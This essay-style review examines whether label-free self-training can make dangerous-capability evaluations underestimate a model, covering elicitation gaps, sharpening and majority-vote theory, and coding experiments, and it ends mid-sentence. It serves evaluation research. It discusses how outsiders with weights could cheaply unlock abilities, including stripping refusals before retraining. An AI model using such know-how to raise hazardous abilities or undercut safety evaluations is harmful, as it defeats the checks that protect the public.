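# Label-free self-training and the reliability of dangerous-capability evaluations

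## What a capability ceiling is and how self-training could break it

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do things that would help someone cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or working out how to make a pathogen. A low score can be used to argue that the model needs no special safeguards against a harm because it lacks the ability to cause it. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call this argument an inability safety case in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, an account of Google DeepMind's strategy. The argument depends on a capability ceiling, the highest level of an ability that evaluators report a model to have or to be within easy reach of.

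A model can change after evaluators test it, because anyone who has its weights, the numbers that define it, can keep training it. Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of hacking exercises, and the evaluators report that it is well below the level at which it would help a real attacker. Somebody then gets the weights, has the model write thousands of attempts at similar exercises, and trains it on those attempts without checking whether any worked. If the retrained model solves 60%, the reported ceiling was wrong, even though the evaluators scored every exercise correctly.

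Self-training means fine-tuning a model on its own outputs. It can improve the model even though the model receives no outside information. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) raised one model's score on a coding benchmark from 42.4% to 55.3% by training it on its own unchecked samples. Whether such gains carry over to dangerous abilities, and whether they are large enough to make evaluators' ceilings wrong, depends on how evaluators determine those ceilings.

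### The four steps of a capability evaluation

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* divides a capability evaluation into four steps and illustrates them with a company that lets an AI model write its software. The risk is that the model plants backdoors, which are hidden flaws that let an intruder in later.

1. Choose a risk measure. Here it is the number of backdoors the model inserts over the whole time the company uses it.
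2. Build a proxy task, a safe stand-in for the dangerous activity. The researchers write programming problems in which the model tries to insert a backdoor while monitors watch.
3. Elicit the ability. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, prompts the model to carry out the most promising attacks.
4. Extrapolate. From the results on the proxy task the researchers estimate, conservatively, how many backdoors to expect in real use.

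Proxy tasks are unavoidable in the most dangerous domains. As Shah and colleagues point out, nobody can ethically test whether a model helps an amateur build a bioweapon. Evaluators can instead test whether it helps the amateur pass a multiple-choice exam on synthesising a pathogen.

Self-training matters at the third step, elicitation. Elicitation means any effort to make a model show its full ability on a task, by prompting, tools, repeated sampling or fine-tuning. Completing a task proves that a model can do it, but a model that fails may either lack the ability or have been poorly elicited, and evaluators cannot tell which from the score alone. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that a score is a lower bound on ability. Its best example comes from a hacking benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited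 only 5% of buffer overflows, flaws that let a program write past the memory set aside for it. With better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, a later project got the same model to exploit 71% of them at the first attempt and 100% over several attempts.

The elicitation gap is the difference between the score an evaluation reports and the score the same weights reach with more elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, uses the term for a problem that three testing organisations (Apollo Research, METR and the UK AI Security Institute) had already identified. In the buffer-overflow case, the gap was 66 points on a single attempt.

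Barnett and Thiergart go further and argue that evaluations cannot establish an upper bound at all. That seems right for an AI system acting on its own against its makers' wishes, because it might use abilities that no human tester found. They acknowledge that misuse by people is more tractable, since the evaluator need only consider what people can get out of the model. For this case, Redwood Research proposes a workable test using a red team of a hundred full-time contractors. Such a team probably outmatches any lone terrorist, so if the contractors fail, the terrorist will probably fail too. Shah and colleagues similarly define elicitation in terms of the effort that "a motivated bad actor would carry out", but acknowledge that how much of it an evaluation needs remains an open question.

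On this view, a ceiling for misuse assumes that a red team's greater effort will draw out at least as much capability as attackers can. A cheap new training method can undermine this assumption, since an attacker of modest skill who uses it may outperform a skilled red team that did not. *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart's companion paper, lists elicitation methods unknown to the evaluators as one way an evaluation can fail.

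Redwood Research proposes repeating the evaluation as training methods improve, which works while the weights are only on the developer's own servers. Once the weights are public or stolen, a second evaluation can show that the first was wrong, but the developer can't recall them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly includes harm under malicious fine-tuning in any worst-case assessment of an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) likewise assesses such a model by the capabilities a well-resourced actor could extract through fine-tuning.

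### Sampling and training

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a program draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. Each complete response is one sample, and running the model again on the same prompt can produce a different one.

Temperature controls how often the program draws less likely tokens. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose four candidate tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%. At a temperature of 0.5, the most likely token rises to about 79% and the least likely falls to nearly zero. At a temperature of 2, the most likely token falls to 44% and the least likely rises to 8%.

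Truncation removes unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k truncation keeps the k most probable tokens, so k = 2 leaves the first two in the example. Top-p truncation keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so p = 0.95 leaves three. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced the top-p rule, called nucleus sampling, partly because k is fixed while the number of plausible next tokens may be one at one point in a text and a thousand at another.

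In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies prompts with example responses, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights so that each token of the example becomes more probable given the prompt and the tokens before it. The optimiser minimises −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎), where x is the prompt and yₜ is the token at position t. Reinforcement learning uses responses that the model writes during training. A program gives each response a numerical reward, and the optimiser makes high-reward responses more likely and low-reward ones less likely.

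Self-training can use either method, but it needs something that pushes the model in a particular direction. If a trainer samples at temperature 1 with no truncation and fine-tunes on every sample, each batch changes the weights at random, but the changes average to zero. Zhang and colleagues give a short proof. The average update is the gradient of log p averaged under p itself, which equals the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero. Their own method, simple self-distillation, avoids this by drawing the training samples at a changed temperature and with truncation, so the model learns to imitate an altered version of itself. Reinforcement learning avoids it by using a reward that favours some samples over others.

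### Three scores for one model

Because sampling is random, the same model can get very different scores depending on how many attempts are counted. Pass@1 is the chance that one sample is correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. Majority-vote accuracy is the share of problems on which the model's most frequent answer is correct.

The usual way to estimate pass@k comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They draw n samples for a problem, count the c correct ones, and compute

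pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of k-sized selections that contain no correct sample. They then average over problems.

Suppose a model answers one maths problem ten times and the correct answer, 12, comes up three times. Pass@1 is 0.3. There are 252 ways to pick five of the ten samples, and 21 of them contain no correct answer, so pass@5 is 231/252, or about 0.92. Unlike pass@1 and pass@5, the majority vote also depends on how often the seven wrong answers agree with each other. If no wrong answer appears more than twice, 12 wins the vote and the problem counts as solved. If four of the seven are 15, then 15 wins and the problem counts as failed.

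The three scores also differ in what someone would need to exploit them. Chen and colleagues note that pass@k is equivalent to having an oracle that knows the tests pick the best of k samples. A majority vote needs no oracle, and neither does choosing the sample to which the model gave the highest average probability. One of their models solved 37.7% of a set of programming problems with a single sample. Choosing among 100 samples by average probability raised this to 44.5%, and choosing with the tests raised it to 77.5%.

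Voting left a similar shortfall on *HARP* (2024), a benchmark of hard maths problems. Pass@1 was 57.3% and pass@64 was 85.7%, but a majority vote over 64 samples reached only 66.3%. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) describes the gap between pass@k and the vote as headroom, because the correct answer is among the samples but voting fails to select it. In both experiments, the model's own signals achieved less than a third of the improvement over a single sample that an oracle could achieve. These results come from selecting among finished samples, and training on such signals may do better or worse, but they give a first idea of how much an outside check would help.

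### Three grades of supervision

Research on self-improving models often groups together methods that require very different things from the trainer. The methods that matter for capability ceilings fall into three grades based on these requirements.

| Grade | What the trainer needs besides prompts and compute | Example: training on hacking exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled | Correct answers, human ratings or a stronger model to imitate | Expert solutions to each exercise |
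| Verifier-based | An automatic outside check of success | A program that confirms the model captured the flag, a secret string hidden in the target |
| Label-free | Nothing | The model's own attempts, right or wrong |

The published vocabulary does not quite match this division. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) uses "unsupervised" for any reinforcement learning without human-made labels, including rewards drawn from outside text or from checks that are easier than solving the problem. Only what the paper calls intrinsic rewards, which come from the model's confidence or from agreement among its samples, are label-free in the strict sense. In the simplest version, the program draws several answers to a question and gives a reward of 1 to every response that matches the most common answer and 0 to the rest.

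Label-free training can sometimes work as well as labelled training. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere fine-tuned models on labels that the models had generated themselves, and matched training on correct labels in three tasks: checking maths solutions, judging whether statements are true, and comparing assistants' replies. This is limited evidence about dangerous abilities. The tasks asked for a verdict on a given text, which is very different from carrying out an attack. The models were also raw pretrained ones before self-training, and these may have more unshown ability to bring out than the finished assistants that companies release.

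Label-free training still deserves the most attention because of who could use it. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* says that malicious actors differ in their technical ability to apply elicitation methods, their subject expertise for writing prompts and judging outputs, and their computing power. Labelled training on a dangerous subject requires that subject expertise, or data that only experts can produce. A verifier can replace the expert where one exists. Hacking exercises have a built-in verifier, but a laboratory protocol for growing a pathogen can't be checked automatically without trying it. A label-free method would need neither expert nor verifier. Its user would still have to know how to run a training job and pay for the hardware, but neither requirement is specific to the dangerous subject. The user may not even need to supply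 prompts, since in *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) the model writes its own questions.

Label-free training takes little to start, which helps defenders too. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that fine-tuning can bring out abilities beyond what humans can demonstrate: "We can't train on examples we don't have." Label-free training needs no such examples, so an evaluator can at least try it on those abilities.

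### When the threat is real

Self-training makes a capability ceiling wrong only if it raises the dangerous ability itself, and raises it beyond the level the evaluator's own elicitation reached.

A better score in maths or everyday programming does not satisfy the condition on dangerous ability, because the model may lack the relevant knowledge. A model trained on almost no text about a pathogen has little knowledge of it for self-training to draw out. Developers can arrange for this through careful selection of training data, which the Singapore Consensus describes as the state-of-the-art way to keep a model benign when others modify it.

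METR's (2024) elicitation guidelines distinguish "real" failures, which have no obvious fix, from "spurious" ones, such as refusing on ethical grounds, getting the answer format wrong or giving up with most of the budget unspent. Evaluators who follow the guidelines fix the spurious failures before they report a score. If self-training mostly fixes the same failures, the reported score already includes what an attacker would gain from it. METR also asks for at least basic fine-tuning, whereas the techniques listed by the AI Security Institute are prompts, tools, choosing the best of several responses, scaffolds and groups of cooperating models. A gain from fine-tuning is therefore more likely to surprise an evaluator who uses only the Institute's techniques. A safety margin can cover part of that gain, and another METR (2024) report proposes one for abilities that later training might unlock,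 including training by outsiders with stolen weights.

Suppose, in the hacking example, that the danger threshold is 50%. The model solves 20% of the exercises in one plain attempt and 45% with good tools and several tries. Self-training then doubles the plain-attempt score to 40%, a striking training result that would break a ceiling of 20% but not one of 45%. The same tools and retries might raise the retrained model's score from 40% to 60%, past both the ceiling and the threshold, or they might add almost nothing because training has already produced the gains they used to provide. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the original and retrained models with full elicitation on both, because a single plain attempt from each doesn't show how much the tools and retries would add.

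## Theory: when sharpening raises accuracy and when it cannot

Self-training can improve a model's answers even though it adds no new information. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, implies that reprocessing what a model already contains cannot create information. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains the improvement by separating what a model contains from what it can produce with little computation. The probability of a finished response is easy to compute by multiplying its token probabilities. Finding the most probable response is far harder, because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length, and in the worst case the problem is NP-hard. A model may therefore assign the highest probability to a good response that ordinary sampling seldom produces. In such a case, self-training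 does the search once, during training, so that later users don't have to.

A toy model with two-token responses shows how choosing one token at a time can miss the most likely response. The first token is A with probability 60% and B with probability 40%. After A, three continuations are equally likely, so each full response that starts with A has a probability of 20%. After B, one continuation has a probability of 90%, which gives that full response a probability of 36%. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, starts with A and ends on a 20% response. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 makes this worse by raising A's share of first tokens to 69%. Squaring the probabilities of whole responses and rescaling them instead favors B, with 52% of the probability on responses that start with it. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward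 RL, and Self-Distillation*, prove the general result that adjusting next-token probabilities cannot reproduce the whole-response calculation without information about the continuations that could follow each token.

Sharpening means moving a model's probability towards the responses with the highest self-reward, a score computed from the model alone. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the starting model gives to response y on prompt x. Huang and colleagues build their theory on the simplest self-reward,

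r(y | x) = log π(y | x),

and write y\*(x) for the response that maximises it. A trained model is (ε, δ)-sharpened if it gives y\*(x) a probability of at least 1 − δ on all but a fraction ε of prompts. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, for example, the trained model must produce the starting model's most likely response at least 80% of the time on nine prompts out of ten. Correctness appears nowhere in the definition. If the most likely response is wrong, a perfectly sharpened model gives the wrong response every time.

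### How many samples sharpening needs

The basic algorithm, SFT-Sharpening, uses supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and has four steps.

1. Draw a set of prompts.
2. Sample N responses to each prompt from the starting model.
3. Compute the log-probability of each response and keep the highest-scoring one.
4. Fine-tune the model on the prompts and the responses kept.

The algorithm fails on a prompt if y\*(x) never turns up among the N samples. How often that happens depends on coverage, which Huang and colleagues measure with a coefficient:

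C_cov = E[1 / π(y\*(x) | x)],

where E is the average over prompts. If the most likely response has a probability of 1/1000 on every prompt, C_cov is 1,000. Because the coefficient averages reciprocals, the hardest prompts dominate it. With a probability of 1/10 on half the prompts and 1/1000 on the other half, C_cov is 505, although the average probability is about 5%.

If the most likely response has probability 1/1000, a batch of 50 samples contains it about 5% of the time, a batch of 1,000 about 63% of the time, and a batch of 4,600 about 99% of the time. The general theorem requires N of about C_cov/ε, multiplied by a factor that grows slowly as δ shrinks. For ε = 0.1, that is about 10,000 samples per prompt. This exceeds 4,600 because C_cov is an average, and a tenth of the prompts could be up to ten times harder than that average.

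Huang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of samples needed. In the worst case, an algorithm that draws the same number of samples for every prompt, and learns about the starting model only from those samples and their probabilities, needs about C_cov · log|Π| / ε² samples in total, where |Π| is the number of models that training could produce. SFT-Sharpening matches this bound up to logarithmic factors and its dependence on δ. A variant that adapts the number of samples to each prompt replaces the 1/ε² with 1/ε, but the number it needs still grows with C_cov.

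Drawing ten thousand short samples per prompt takes computing time but no expertise, so a response probability of 1/1000 would not protect a model against a patient attacker. But a response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, has a total probability of about 1 in 38,000, and at 1,000 tokens the probability is too small for any practical amount of sampling. Huang and colleagues therefore extend their results to responses that are nearly the most likely, which requires much less coverage. Voting on final answers instead avoids the problem by pooling all the responses that reach the same answer.

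A correct response must also outscore the wrong responses in its batch to be selected. Suppose the correct response has a probability of 1/1000 and a wrong one has a probability of 1/100. In a batch of 1,000 samples, the wrong response is almost certain to appear, and it always outscores the correct one. Drawing more samples only makes the wrong response more likely to be selected. A verifier would keep the correct response whatever its rank, which is the main theoretical difference between verifier-based and label-free training.

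### Exploration and repeated rounds

Reinforcement learning can, in theory, reduce the need for coverage. Huang and colleagues analyse XPO, an algorithm that adds a bonus for exploring responses the model has rarely tried. They obtain a sample requirement that depends on how much the algorithm can infer about untried responses from tried ones, rather than on C_cov. In their main example, the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of d known features, up to a constant for each prompt. The algorithm can then estimate the weights from a modest number of samples and use them to identify the best response, even if it has never sampled that response. For some models of this kind, SFT-Sharpening needs a number of samples exponential in d, whereas XPO needs only a polynomial number.

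The result assumes that the most likely response is more probable than every other by a fixed ratio, and that the set of possible models has enough structure for such inferences. Nobody has shown that a large neural network meets the second condition to a useful degree. Even when both conditions hold, exploration finds the response that scores highest under the starting model, so it can't find a correct response that scores low.

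Repeating the process for several rounds also seems to help overcome poor coverage. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that a single round can fail when coverage is poor, but that the influence of the starting model's coverage coefficient (κ₀ in their notation) shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. They suggest that the model becomes consistent with itself in early rounds and then learns efficiently from that stable base in later ones.

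The guarantee is weaker than it looks. It concerns the final model's confidence in its own most likely response, which need be neither correct nor the response that the starting model rated highest. The error bound is also proportional to

1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2),

where T is the number of rounds, n is the number of samples per round and c is the lowest probability that any model in the sequence, including the starting model, gives to its own top response. It follows from these definitions that κ₀ can't exceed 1/c. The term that shrinks is therefore never larger than the term that stays, and further rounds can at best halve the bound. The theorem explains why repeated self-training settles down, but gives little reason to expect it to rescue a model with poor coverage.

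### When confidence tracks correctness

Everything so far concerns reaching the most likely response. Whether that helps depends on how a model's confidence relates to correctness, and Tomihari and Sato give the exact relation. They study the power distribution, which raises the probability of every whole response to a power α and rescales:

π_α(y | x) ∝ π(y | x)^α.

The power distribution with exponent α equals the starting model at α = 1 and concentrates on the most likely response as α grows. If reinforcement learning uses the starting model's log-probability as the reward and subtracts a penalty of β times the KL divergence (a measure of how far the trained model has moved from the starting one), the optimum is the same distribution with α = 1 + 1/β.

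Let R(α) be the accuracy on one prompt. Then

dR/dα = Cov(correctness, log π),

where the covariance is over responses drawn from π_α. When each response is simply right or wrong, the covariance equals R(1 − R) times the difference between the average log-probability of the right responses and that of the wrong ones. A little more sharpening therefore raises accuracy exactly when right responses are, on average, the more probable ones. If the model is always wrong on a prompt, R is zero and sharpening changes nothing.

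The covariance can change sign as α increases. Suppose four correct responses have a probability of 10% each, one wrong response has 15%, and 45 other wrong responses have 1% each. Accuracy starts at 40%. At α = 2 it rises to 60%, because sharpening suppresses the many unlikely wrong responses. At α = 4 it falls to 44%, and it approaches zero as α grows further, because the single most likely response is wrong. The model's confidence rises throughout, so a trainer who monitored only confidence would miss the decline in accuracy.

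Experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, show how much of the benefit carries over to a trained model. On a test of 500 competition problems, the model scored 50.8% with ordinary sampling and 71.4% with slow, approximate sampling from the power distribution with α = 4. Tomihari and Sato then fine-tuned the model on power samples for 500 other problems, with no answer key, which raised its score with ordinary sampling to 64.3%, a gain of 13.5 points. At a temperature of 0.25, however, the original model scored 68.3% and the trained model 72.2%, so self-training added 3.9 points for an evaluator who was already using a low temperature.

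In a control network with random weights, confidence carries no information about correctness. Power sampling raised the network's average log-probability per token from −13.4 to −12.4, but accuracy stayed at zero.

Huang and colleagues tested SFT-Sharpening on four pairs of models and tasks, with 50 samples per prompt. Compared with greedy decoding from the starting model, accuracy rose by about 19% for the small model Phi-3.5-Mini on competition maths, but by less than 2% for the same model on school maths problems. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, and picking a checkpoint by its accuracy requires correct answers. In related tests without training, choosing the most probable of N samples sometimes became less accurate as N grew. In some cases the model was too weak for its probabilities to be a useful guide. In others the method favoured short responses, which can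 be more probable because they have fewer token probabilities to multiply, but which leave no room for step-by-step working.

### Majority voting

Many label-free methods reward agreement instead of probability. He et al. analyse the simplest of these, which gives a response a reward of 1 if its answer matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise. Training maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the current model. The standard solution multiplies the current model's probability of each response by e^(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

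Let p be the total probability of all responses that end in the majority answer. Multiplication turns p into p·e^(1/β) and leaves the remaining 1 − p unchanged. Dividing by the new total gives

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

Each update multiplies the odds of the majority answer, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β). With β = 1 the factor is about 2.72, so an answer that starts with probability 0.40 rises to about 0.64, 0.83 and 0.93 in three updates. The probability keeps rising because the trainer measures the KL divergence from the latest model each time. If the trainer always measured it from the original model, the optimum would stay at 0.64. Each update raises the probability of every response that ends in the majority answer by the same factor, so it does not favour sound reasoning over a lucky guess with the same result.

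He and colleagues prove that p converges to 1 under two assumptions:

- The majority answer stays the same throughout training.
- Each update increases p.

The second assumption is too weak as worded, because p could climb from 0.40 to 0.45 to 0.475, level off at 0.5, and still satisfy it. The full proof makes the stronger assumption that each real update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the ideal one. The shortfall 1 − p then eventually shrinks by a roughly constant factor per update. For ideal updates, that factor is e^(−1/β), or 0.37 when β = 1.

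A small check on four maths problems, with 1,024 samples per step, supported this. On each problem, the most common answer stayed the same throughout, and its share of samples rose from between 7% and 15% to more than 98% after 50 steps. The method only needs an answer to be more common than any other, even if it appears in just 7% of samples. If that answer is correct, an evaluator who judged the model by single attempts before training would badly underestimate the accuracy the model could reach with training.

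Two other papers prove similar results. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) shows that majority-vote rewards drive the probability of the most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is right. The proof in *PowerFlow* (2026) averages the reward over all the batches the model might produce, so it need not assume that the winner of each sampled vote stays the same.

With few samples, the winner of a majority vote can vary by chance. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate this sampling noise from the deeper problem that the model's most frequent answer may be wrong. They consider questions with two possible answers. If each sample is right with probability ρ, the chance that a vote of m samples misses the model's more frequent answer is at most e^(−2m(ρ − 1/2)²). For ρ = 0.6, the bound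 is 13% with 101 samples and 0.03% with 401. For ρ = 0.4 the bounds are the same, but the more frequent answer is now the wrong one, so more samples make the vote more likely to pick it. Wang and colleagues conclude that without outside supervision, a trainer generally can't tell a decisive wrong vote from a decisive right one.

### A worked example with 100 problems

Suppose a test has 100 problems of four kinds. A trainer applies the majority-vote update to each problem, with enough samples to identify the most frequent answer. The table gives the probability of the correct answer at the start, after three full updates with β = 1, and in the limit.

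| Problems | Start | Three updates | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 easy ones | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 30 where the correct answer is the most frequent | 0.40 | 0.93 | 1 |
| 20 where a wrong answer has 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 20 that the model never solves | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Pass@1** | **45%** | **58%** | **60%** |
| **Pass@10** | **79%** | **65%** | **60%** |

Pass@1 rises from 45% to 60% without any correct labels. Most of the gain comes from the 30 problems on which the correct answer was already the most common but appeared in only 40% of samples. On the 20 problems where a wrong answer was the most common, the starting model could sometimes answer correctly, and training removes that ability. With a very large number of attempts, the starting model solves 80 problems, while the fully sharpened model solves 60 however many attempts it gets.

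The evaluator could have found the 60% before any training by measuring the starting model's majority-vote accuracy with many samples. A ceiling based on pass@1 would be 15 points too low. One based on pass@k with a large k would be 80%, which is more than sharpening can reach in this example. An attacker who has a verifier could reach that 80% by sampling from the starting model until an attempt works, and would succeed less often if they sharpened the model first.

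Whether sharpening helps depends on the mix of problems. If only 10 problems were of the second kind and 40 of the third, sharpening would lower pass@1 from 43% to 40%.

### The gap between generating and verifying

A model can also judge its answers explicitly when prompted to mark each one as correct or incorrect. These judgements may contain information that neither probability nor voting reveals. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures their value by the generation–verification gap, which is the accuracy of the model's samples when weighted by its verdicts, minus their unweighted accuracy. Suppose 45 of 100 samples are correct, and the model approves 36 of the correct ones and 24 of the wrong ones. Of the 60 approved samples, 36 are correct, so accuracy rises from 45% to 60% and the gap is 15 percentage points.

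Training can exploit the gap only if the samples differ in quality, the verdicts are informative, and the fine-tuned model reproduces the filtered samples faithfully. The gain in accuracy is then at least the gap minus the error made in reproducing them. Voting fits the same scheme, with the majority vote as the verifier. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) takes this approach and finds a positive gap on three maths datasets, meaning that voting was more accurate than single samples there. By this measure, the 100-problem example also has a gap of 15 points.

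Song and colleagues measured the gap in raw pretrained models from several families. In the smallest models, such as Qwen-1.5 0.5B, the gap was zero or negative with nearly every way of asking for a verdict, even though the models solved some problems. With the better ways of asking, the relative gap (the gap as a share of the distance to a perfect score) grew roughly in line with the logarithm of the computing power used for pretraining. A failure of self-training on a small model is therefore weak evidence about a large one. The models in this experiment date from 2024 or earlier, and current models have had far more pretraining.

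The gap fell to about zero within a handful of training rounds, in large models as well as small ones, while the samples became less diverse. In *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) model this levelling-off with two differential equations in which the gap drives improvement, which in turn closes the gap. Capability approaches a limit exponentially, and that limit depends on the size of the initial gap. However, "capability" in these equations means low uncertainty, so a model that became more confident in wrong answers would count as improving. The equations are useful for predicting when training will stop changing a model, but much less useful for predicting its accuracy.

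The kind of gap matters for dangerous subjects that depend on specialist facts. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes factual gaps, where a model recognises a fact it cannot recall, from computational gaps, where checking a solution takes less work than finding it. The researchers taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and tested recall and recognition throughout. The models always learned to recognise the facts before they could recall them. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, recall collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly and levelled off higher.

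The pattern also appeared in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on real data. The models could neither recall nor recognise facts with little public coverage, such as old lottery numbers. With somewhat more coverage they could recognise facts but not recall them, and with ample coverage they could do both. A model that has seen a hazardous fact only a few times might recognise it without being able to recall it, and a test that asks for the fact outright would miss this knowledge.

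Self-training might not bring out such a fact. The model has to produce the fact at least occasionally before it can select it as correct, and recall in the middle group can be close to zero. This may be why Song and colleagues found that most models could not improve themselves on tasks that involve retrieving information. An attacker could avoid this problem by supplying a list of candidate answers, but would need some knowledge of the subject to write one. Recognition can also mislead. When Davidson and colleagues replaced a fact with a new version, the models recalled only the new version but still accepted both as true.

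### What the theorems leave out

Sharpening theory treats each prompt separately, but a network uses the same weights for all of them. He et al. found that training on a single problem could correct a model's answers to unseen problems, even when the rewarded answer was mostly wrong. The 60% in the worked example is therefore not a strict limit for a real network, because training on some problems could make it better or worse at others.

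In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) give an account that includes such links. They argue that several label-free methods search for the set of answers that is easiest to predict as a whole, and they prove that this optimises a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. One of these methods is internal coherence maximization, which produced the self-generated labels in the Anthropic experiments described earlier. Suppose a model judges that A is better than B and that B is better than C, but leans slightly towards C over A. Sharpening each judgement separately would reinforce the contradiction, whereas a search for coherence could reverse the weakest judgement. On this account, an answer that is not the most likely on its own prompt can still be chosen if the model's other answers support it.

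The two main theories also differ in what sharpening favours. In Huang and colleagues' theory it is the model's most likely response, and in He and colleagues' it is the most frequent final answer. Suppose forty different solutions, each with a probability of 1%, all lead to the answer 12, and one terse response with a probability of 5% gives 15. Choosing the most likely response gives 15, while voting on the final answer gives 12. Voting will often work better, but it requires answers that a program can compare. A plan for an intrusion or a laboratory protocol has no final answer to count, so an attacker would have to use likelihood or the model's own judgements instead.

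The guarantee for SFT-Sharpening also assumes realizability, meaning that some setting of the network's weights reproduces the distribution of the selected responses. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this is a substantial assumption. Training can replace many independent attempts made in parallel, but not, in general, a long chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before. If a task needs such a chain, the sharpened model still has to write it out.

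None of the theorems establishes that a model's more confident answers are more likely to be correct in a dangerous domain. The positive evidence comes mostly from mathematics and similar reasoning tasks, on which developers train their models heavily. If a developer has filtered a subject out of the training data, the model's most likely answer may reflect only what sounds plausible. A finished assistant's most likely response to a dangerous request may be a refusal, in which case sharpening would make refusals more frequent. An attacker could delete the refusals before training without any expertise, but the model might still rank the remaining responses poorly.

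Evaluators who have a proxy test with known answers can check whether sharpening would help. They can sample responses from the starting model and compare the average log-probability of the right and wrong ones on each question. Tomihari and Sato's identity implies that at least a little sharpening would help if the right ones have the higher average. Evaluators can similarly forecast the effect of training on majority votes by comparing majority-vote accuracy with pass@1. An attacker with no answer key cannot make either comparison, and may be unable to tell whether the retrained model has become more accurate or only more certain.

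## Fine-tuning on raw samples: the coding experiments

Simple self-distillation (SSD) fine-tunes a model on its own responses, drawing one per prompt and keeping it whether or not it works. The methods in the sharpening theory instead select the most probable response, the most common answer, or the samples that the model itself approves. If SSD raised a dangerous ability, almost anyone with the weights and a list of prompts could use it to do so. The best evidence on SSD's effects comes from programming, where researchers can score the retrained model with test cases not used in training.

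### The Apple study

Zhang and colleagues at Apple took about 10,000 competitive-programming problems from a public dataset and used only the problem statements. Six open-weight models each wrote one solution per problem, with temperature and truncation settings chosen for that model. A simple filter removed empty responses and single-line stubs, but nobody ran the code. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on its own solutions using standard supervised fine-tuning.

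The researchers tested the models on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that sorts competitive-programming problems by date. Their main test, version 6, has 131 problems from February to May 2025, and they drew ten samples for each. "Instruct" models answer fairly directly, while "thinking" models first write out their reasoning at length.

| Model | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@5 before | Pass@5 after |
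|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 42.4% | 55.3% | 53.5% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0% | 41.5% | 41.0% | 56.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.7% | 16.2% | 23.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1% | 68.2% | 76.7% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.5% | 57.8% | 67.5% | 71.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.1% | 74.4% | 86.1% | 88.0% |

All six models improved, but by very different amounts. Qwen3-30B-Instruct gained 12.9 points, equivalent to about 17 of the 131 problems, while its thinking counterpart gained 2.1 points, equivalent to fewer than three. Qwen3-30B-Instruct improved most on hard problems, where its pass@1 rose from 18.3% to 33.6% and its pass@5 from 31.1% to 54.1%.

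For all four Qwen models, pass@5 rose by more than pass@1. Pure sharpening raised pass@1 but lowered pass@10 in the earlier 100-problem example, so SSD must be doing something other than just sharpening, at least in these models.

### What a run costs

The study used eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. It doesn't report a running time, but the amount of computation can be estimated from its settings. Each training step processes 32 sequences of at most 65,536 tokens, so the 2,500 steps for an instruct model cover at most 5.2 billion tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter in use, and Qwen3-30B-Instruct uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. That comes to about 9 × 10¹⁹ operations. Attention, the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones, could multiply the total by about five if every sequence were a single text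 of the maximum length.

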